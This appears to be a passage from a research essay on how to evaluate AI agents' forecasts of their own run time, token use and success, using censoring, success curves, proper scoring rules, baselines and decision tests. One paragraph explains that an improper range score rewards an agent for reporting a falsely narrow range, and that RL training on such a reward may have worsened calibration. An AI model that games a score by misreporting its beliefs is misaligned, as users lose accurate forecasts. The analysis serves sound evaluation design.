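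A better way is to treat the broken run as censored: the researcher knows only that the agent had not succeeded when the run broke off, and keeps that information instead of discarding the run. A run that reaches the test's time limit is also censored. If the agent hands in a wrong patch, the run can no longer succeed, so its time to success is infinite rather than censored. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots that move objects between bins. It counts an object lost outside the workspace as infinite time and an attempt still under way at the time limit as censored.

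Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times. Four runs succeed within 10 minutes, and a server crash at 10 minutes ends three others. Of the last three, one succeeds by 30 minutes and two hand in wrong patches. The chance of success by 30 minutes depends on how the researcher treats the three crashed runs:

| Treatment of the crashed runs | Estimated chance of success by 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% |
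| Leave them out | 71% |
| Treat them as censored | 60% |

The last figure comes from the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Six of ten runs had not succeeded after 10 minutes, and two of the three that continued had not succeeded after 30. Multiplying the two shares gives a 40% chance of no success, so the chance of success is 60%.

This works only if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going. A server crash usually meets that condition, but a user stopping a run because it looks hopeless does not. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) proposes a remedy for companies whose employees stop agents early. The company continues a random share of the stopped runs in a sandbox, and if it continues one in four, it counts each of them four times. Lotan and colleagues use this method to set an accurate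 upper limit on the number of steps to success. Counting every stopped run as a miss would make the limit too high, and ignoring the misses that early stopping hides would make it too low.

Scoring only the successful runs makes forecasts look too long. With a 30-minute time limit, every success takes 30 minutes or less, so an honest forecast of an hour can only count as an overestimate. The agent also doesn't know beforehand which of its runs will succeed.

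### Ask for one curve

An agent can forecast both time and success by giving the probability that it will have finished correctly by each of several times. These probabilities form a single curve that rises and then levels off at the probability that the agent ever succeeds. The curve shows whether a success is likely to come early or late, which a forecast of "30 minutes, 70% likely to succeed" does not.

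Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.3 chance of finishing correctly by 10 minutes, 0.6 by 30 minutes, and 0.7 ever. It then hands in a working patch after 20 minutes. Each point on the curve is a yes-or-no forecast with its own squared error, as in the Brier score:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error if it succeeds at 20 minutes | Squared error if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by 10 minutes | 0.3 | No | 0.09 | 0.09 |
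| Correct by 30 minutes | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Correct ever | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The Outcome column describes the successful run. If the server had crashed at 20 minutes, the researcher could still score the 10-minute forecast, but the outcomes of the other two would be unknown. To compensate, the researcher would have to give extra weight to similar runs that nobody interrupted.

The curve also helps a user decide when to give up. If the agent has produced nothing correct after 30 minutes, its own forecast implies that the chance of later success is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 25%.

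Any single number taken from such curves can be misleading. In Arkhangelskiy's robot tests, one control system ranked third of four by average time up to a limit, but first by how often it would beat a person's time. The curves of fast, unreliable systems and slow, reliable ones cross, so the ranking depends on how long the user will wait.

Researchers should draw a separate curve for each task where they have enough runs, because pooling tasks can create a pattern that none of them has. For example, if there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and every 10 minutes half of the unfinished easy runs and a tenth of the unfinished hard ones succeed, the success rate among all unfinished runs is 30% in the first 10 minutes, 24% in the next 10 and 19% in the 10 after that. The overall rate falls because the easy runs finish sooner and more of the remaining runs are hard, but the agent seems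 to be getting stuck. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this argument about METR's time-horizon curves, which some analysts had read as evidence that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

### Use scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, so it suits each point on the curve. For minutes and tokens, the equivalent is the pinball loss, which scores a forecast of a quantile. A 90th-percentile forecast, for example, is a time that the run should exceed only 10% of the time. For a quantile q, the loss is

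q × (actual − forecast) if the run takes longer than the forecast

(1 − q) × (forecast − actual) if it takes less time

If the 90th-percentile forecast is 20 minutes and the run takes 60, the loss is 0.9 × 40 = 36. If the run takes 10, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The penalties are unequal because a 90th-percentile forecast should usually be too high. Raising the forecast by a minute lowers the loss by 0.9 when the run goes over and raises it by 0.1 when it doesn't. These effects balance when the run goes over one time in ten, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the 90th percentile it actually believes.

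When pinball loss is measured in minutes, a few long jobs can dominate the total. To reduce their influence, researchers can score the logarithms of the forecast and actual times instead, which changes the two losses above to 0.99 and 0.07. The score is still proper, because the 90th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 90th percentile. Pinball loss also needs a finite time, so it suits the time until the agent stops. The curve covers the time until the agent succeeds, which has no finite value if it never does.

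A range can be scored the same way. The interval score, which *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses for economic forecasts, adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the actual value to the nearest end of the range. A range of 5 to 40 minutes scores 35 if the run takes 20 minutes and 235 if it takes 60.

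Scores that look sensible can fail this test. Lin and colleagues scored a range as zero if it missed the true value, and otherwise as one minus its width divided by the true value. Suppose an agent thinks it will need 500, 1,000 or 1,500 more tokens, each equally likely. If it honestly reports a range of 500 to 1,500, it scores 0.11 on average, but it would average 0.33 by reporting only 1,000, which is wrong two times in three. If their reinforcement learning used a reward of this form, that could help explain why training sometimes made the ranges contain the true value less often.

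Software researchers long relied on the mean relative error, which divides the size of each error by the actual value. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) calls it the absolute percentage error and notes that it isn't symmetric. The error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high. Someone who forecasts zero minutes for every task therefore scores 100%, which is better than the 200% scored by an agent whose forecasts are always three times the actual duration.

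Low guesses win in less absurd cases too. Suppose a task takes 5, 10 or 40 minutes with equal chances.

| Forecast | Mean relative error | Typical miss | Average pinball loss for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 46% | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 40 minutes | 333% | 3.2 | 10.8 |

A forecast of 10 minutes, the median, scores better than a forecast of 5 on the typical miss and the pinball loss, but worse on the mean relative error. A company that chose its estimating method by mean relative error could end up with one that underestimates most jobs. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual time creates the opposite bias, towards high guesses.

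### Compare with simple forecasts

A good score may only mean that the tasks were easy to predict, so every test needs forecasts that require no knowledge of the agent's own behaviour. The simplest is one constant guess for all tasks. A stricter one is the median for the type of task. Researchers should calculate both from other tasks, since a constant chosen after seeing the results has an unfair advantage. The agent's improvement over a baseline is then

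skill = 1 − agent's score / baseline's score

For GPT-5.4's token forecasts on software problems, with the median of past runs as the baseline, the skill is 15%.

The usual baseline for forecasts made during a run is linear extrapolation, which multiplies the average use per round so far by the number of rounds left. In Lin and colleagues' simulated company, where every run had 12 rounds, agents' storage forecasts were mostly better than extrapolation, but their spending forecasts were often about as good. Extrapolation is too weak a baseline for input tokens, because the agent rereads all earlier rounds in each new one. An agent that adds 3,000 tokens a round has read 165,000 after 10 of 20 rounds. Extrapolation predicts another 165,000, but the agent will read another 465,000. A fair baseline should include that growth and use a typical number of rounds if the total is unknown.

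A trial run is a harder baseline to beat. Smékal found that predicting a new task's cost from other tasks alone gave a median error of 161%. One trial, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten trials reduced it only to 25%. A trial run works as a baseline for a job that an agent repeats every week, but not for a single bug fix, because a successful trial has already fixed the bug and there is nothing left to forecast.

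The last baseline is a person who has watched the agent do similar work and sees the same task description. If that person forecasts as well as the agent does, the agent's access to its own workings gives it no advantage.

### Use enough tasks from enough sources

On a limited budget, running more tasks measures bias more precisely than repeating the same ones. If errors vary between tasks as much as Fable 5.1's did, running 100 tasks once each determines the bias factor to within a factor of about 1.3 either way, with 95% confidence. Running 25 tasks four times each takes the same number of runs but determines it only to within a factor of about 1.6. A sensible plan is to run most tasks once and repeat a random subset often enough to measure how much results vary between runs of the same task.

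Comparing success rates takes many more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and warns that improvements of two to three percentage points may be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain on that benchmark takes about nine runs per problem, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

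Tasks from one source also tend to share errors. If an agent misjudges how long a project's tests take, it will misjudge every bug fix in that project. If 200 tasks come from ten projects, 20 from each, and errors within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the tasks are only as informative about the agent's bias as 42 unrelated tasks. Nguyen and Fithian therefore grouped METR's 228 tasks into 79 families and calculated confidence intervals from the families. They also kept each family together when they split the data into training and test sets, so that a statistical model couldn't score well because it had been trained on a near-copy of a test task.

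Researchers should also report results for each kind of task, because mixing kinds of task can raise the slope by itself.

### Test whether forecasts improve decisions

A forecast can score well without changing anything the user does. When the decision is yes or no, a test can score the decision itself. Suppose a working patch is worth $1 and a bad one costs $3. Attempting the task pays only if the chance of success is above 75%, so the user only needs the forecast to be on the correct side of 75%. Nguyen and Fithian use scores of this kind, with a penalty of 0.75 for each failed attempt and 0.25 for each skipped task that would have succeeded. The Brier score averages such penalties over all thresholds, so two agents with equal Brier scores can differ in value to a user with a particular threshold.

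A first test can use recorded runs, which takes little compute. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) applies rules for stopping coding agents to 147,002 recorded runs, giving each rule the same token budget. It separately tests whether a prediction can distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which a user deciding whether to restart needs to know.

Replays can't show how people respond to a forecast. To test that, researchers could randomly divide a company's agent jobs into three groups. Users would see the agent's forecast in one group, the median past run time for that type of task in another, and neither in the third. Comparing waiting time, cost and how often the jobs produce working results would show whether the agent's forecast helps, and whether it helps more than the median.

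The existing tests each cover part of this protocol:

| Test | What agents forecast | Tasks and runs per model | Baseline | Decision tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi | Seconds or minutes | 68 tasks | Guessing, for pairs of tasks | None |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Minutes | 222 tasks, once each | None | None |
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens | 500 tasks, four times each | None | None |
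| Ouyang and colleagues | Tokens, with ranges | 240 tasks, about eight times each on average | Median of past runs | Stopping, by replay |
| Lin and colleagues | Tokens or company resources, with ranges | 64 or 128 runs per environment | Linear extrapolation, in one environment | Stopping, by replay |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Success | 100 tasks, once each | Guessing, for rankings | None |
| Proposed protocol | Success by each time, plus tokens and requests | 100 or more tasks, some repeated | Constant, task type, extrapolation and a person | Random assignment |

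Lin and colleagues came closest to asking for the curve. Their agents had to say whether they could still finish within a fixed budget, which is a single point on the curve, measured in tokens instead of minutes and answered with a yes or no instead of a probability. Adding the curve to a test like Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's would take little extra work. Their 666 runs without a set duration already have both a runtime and a finished piece of work to grade, so only the forecasts would be new.
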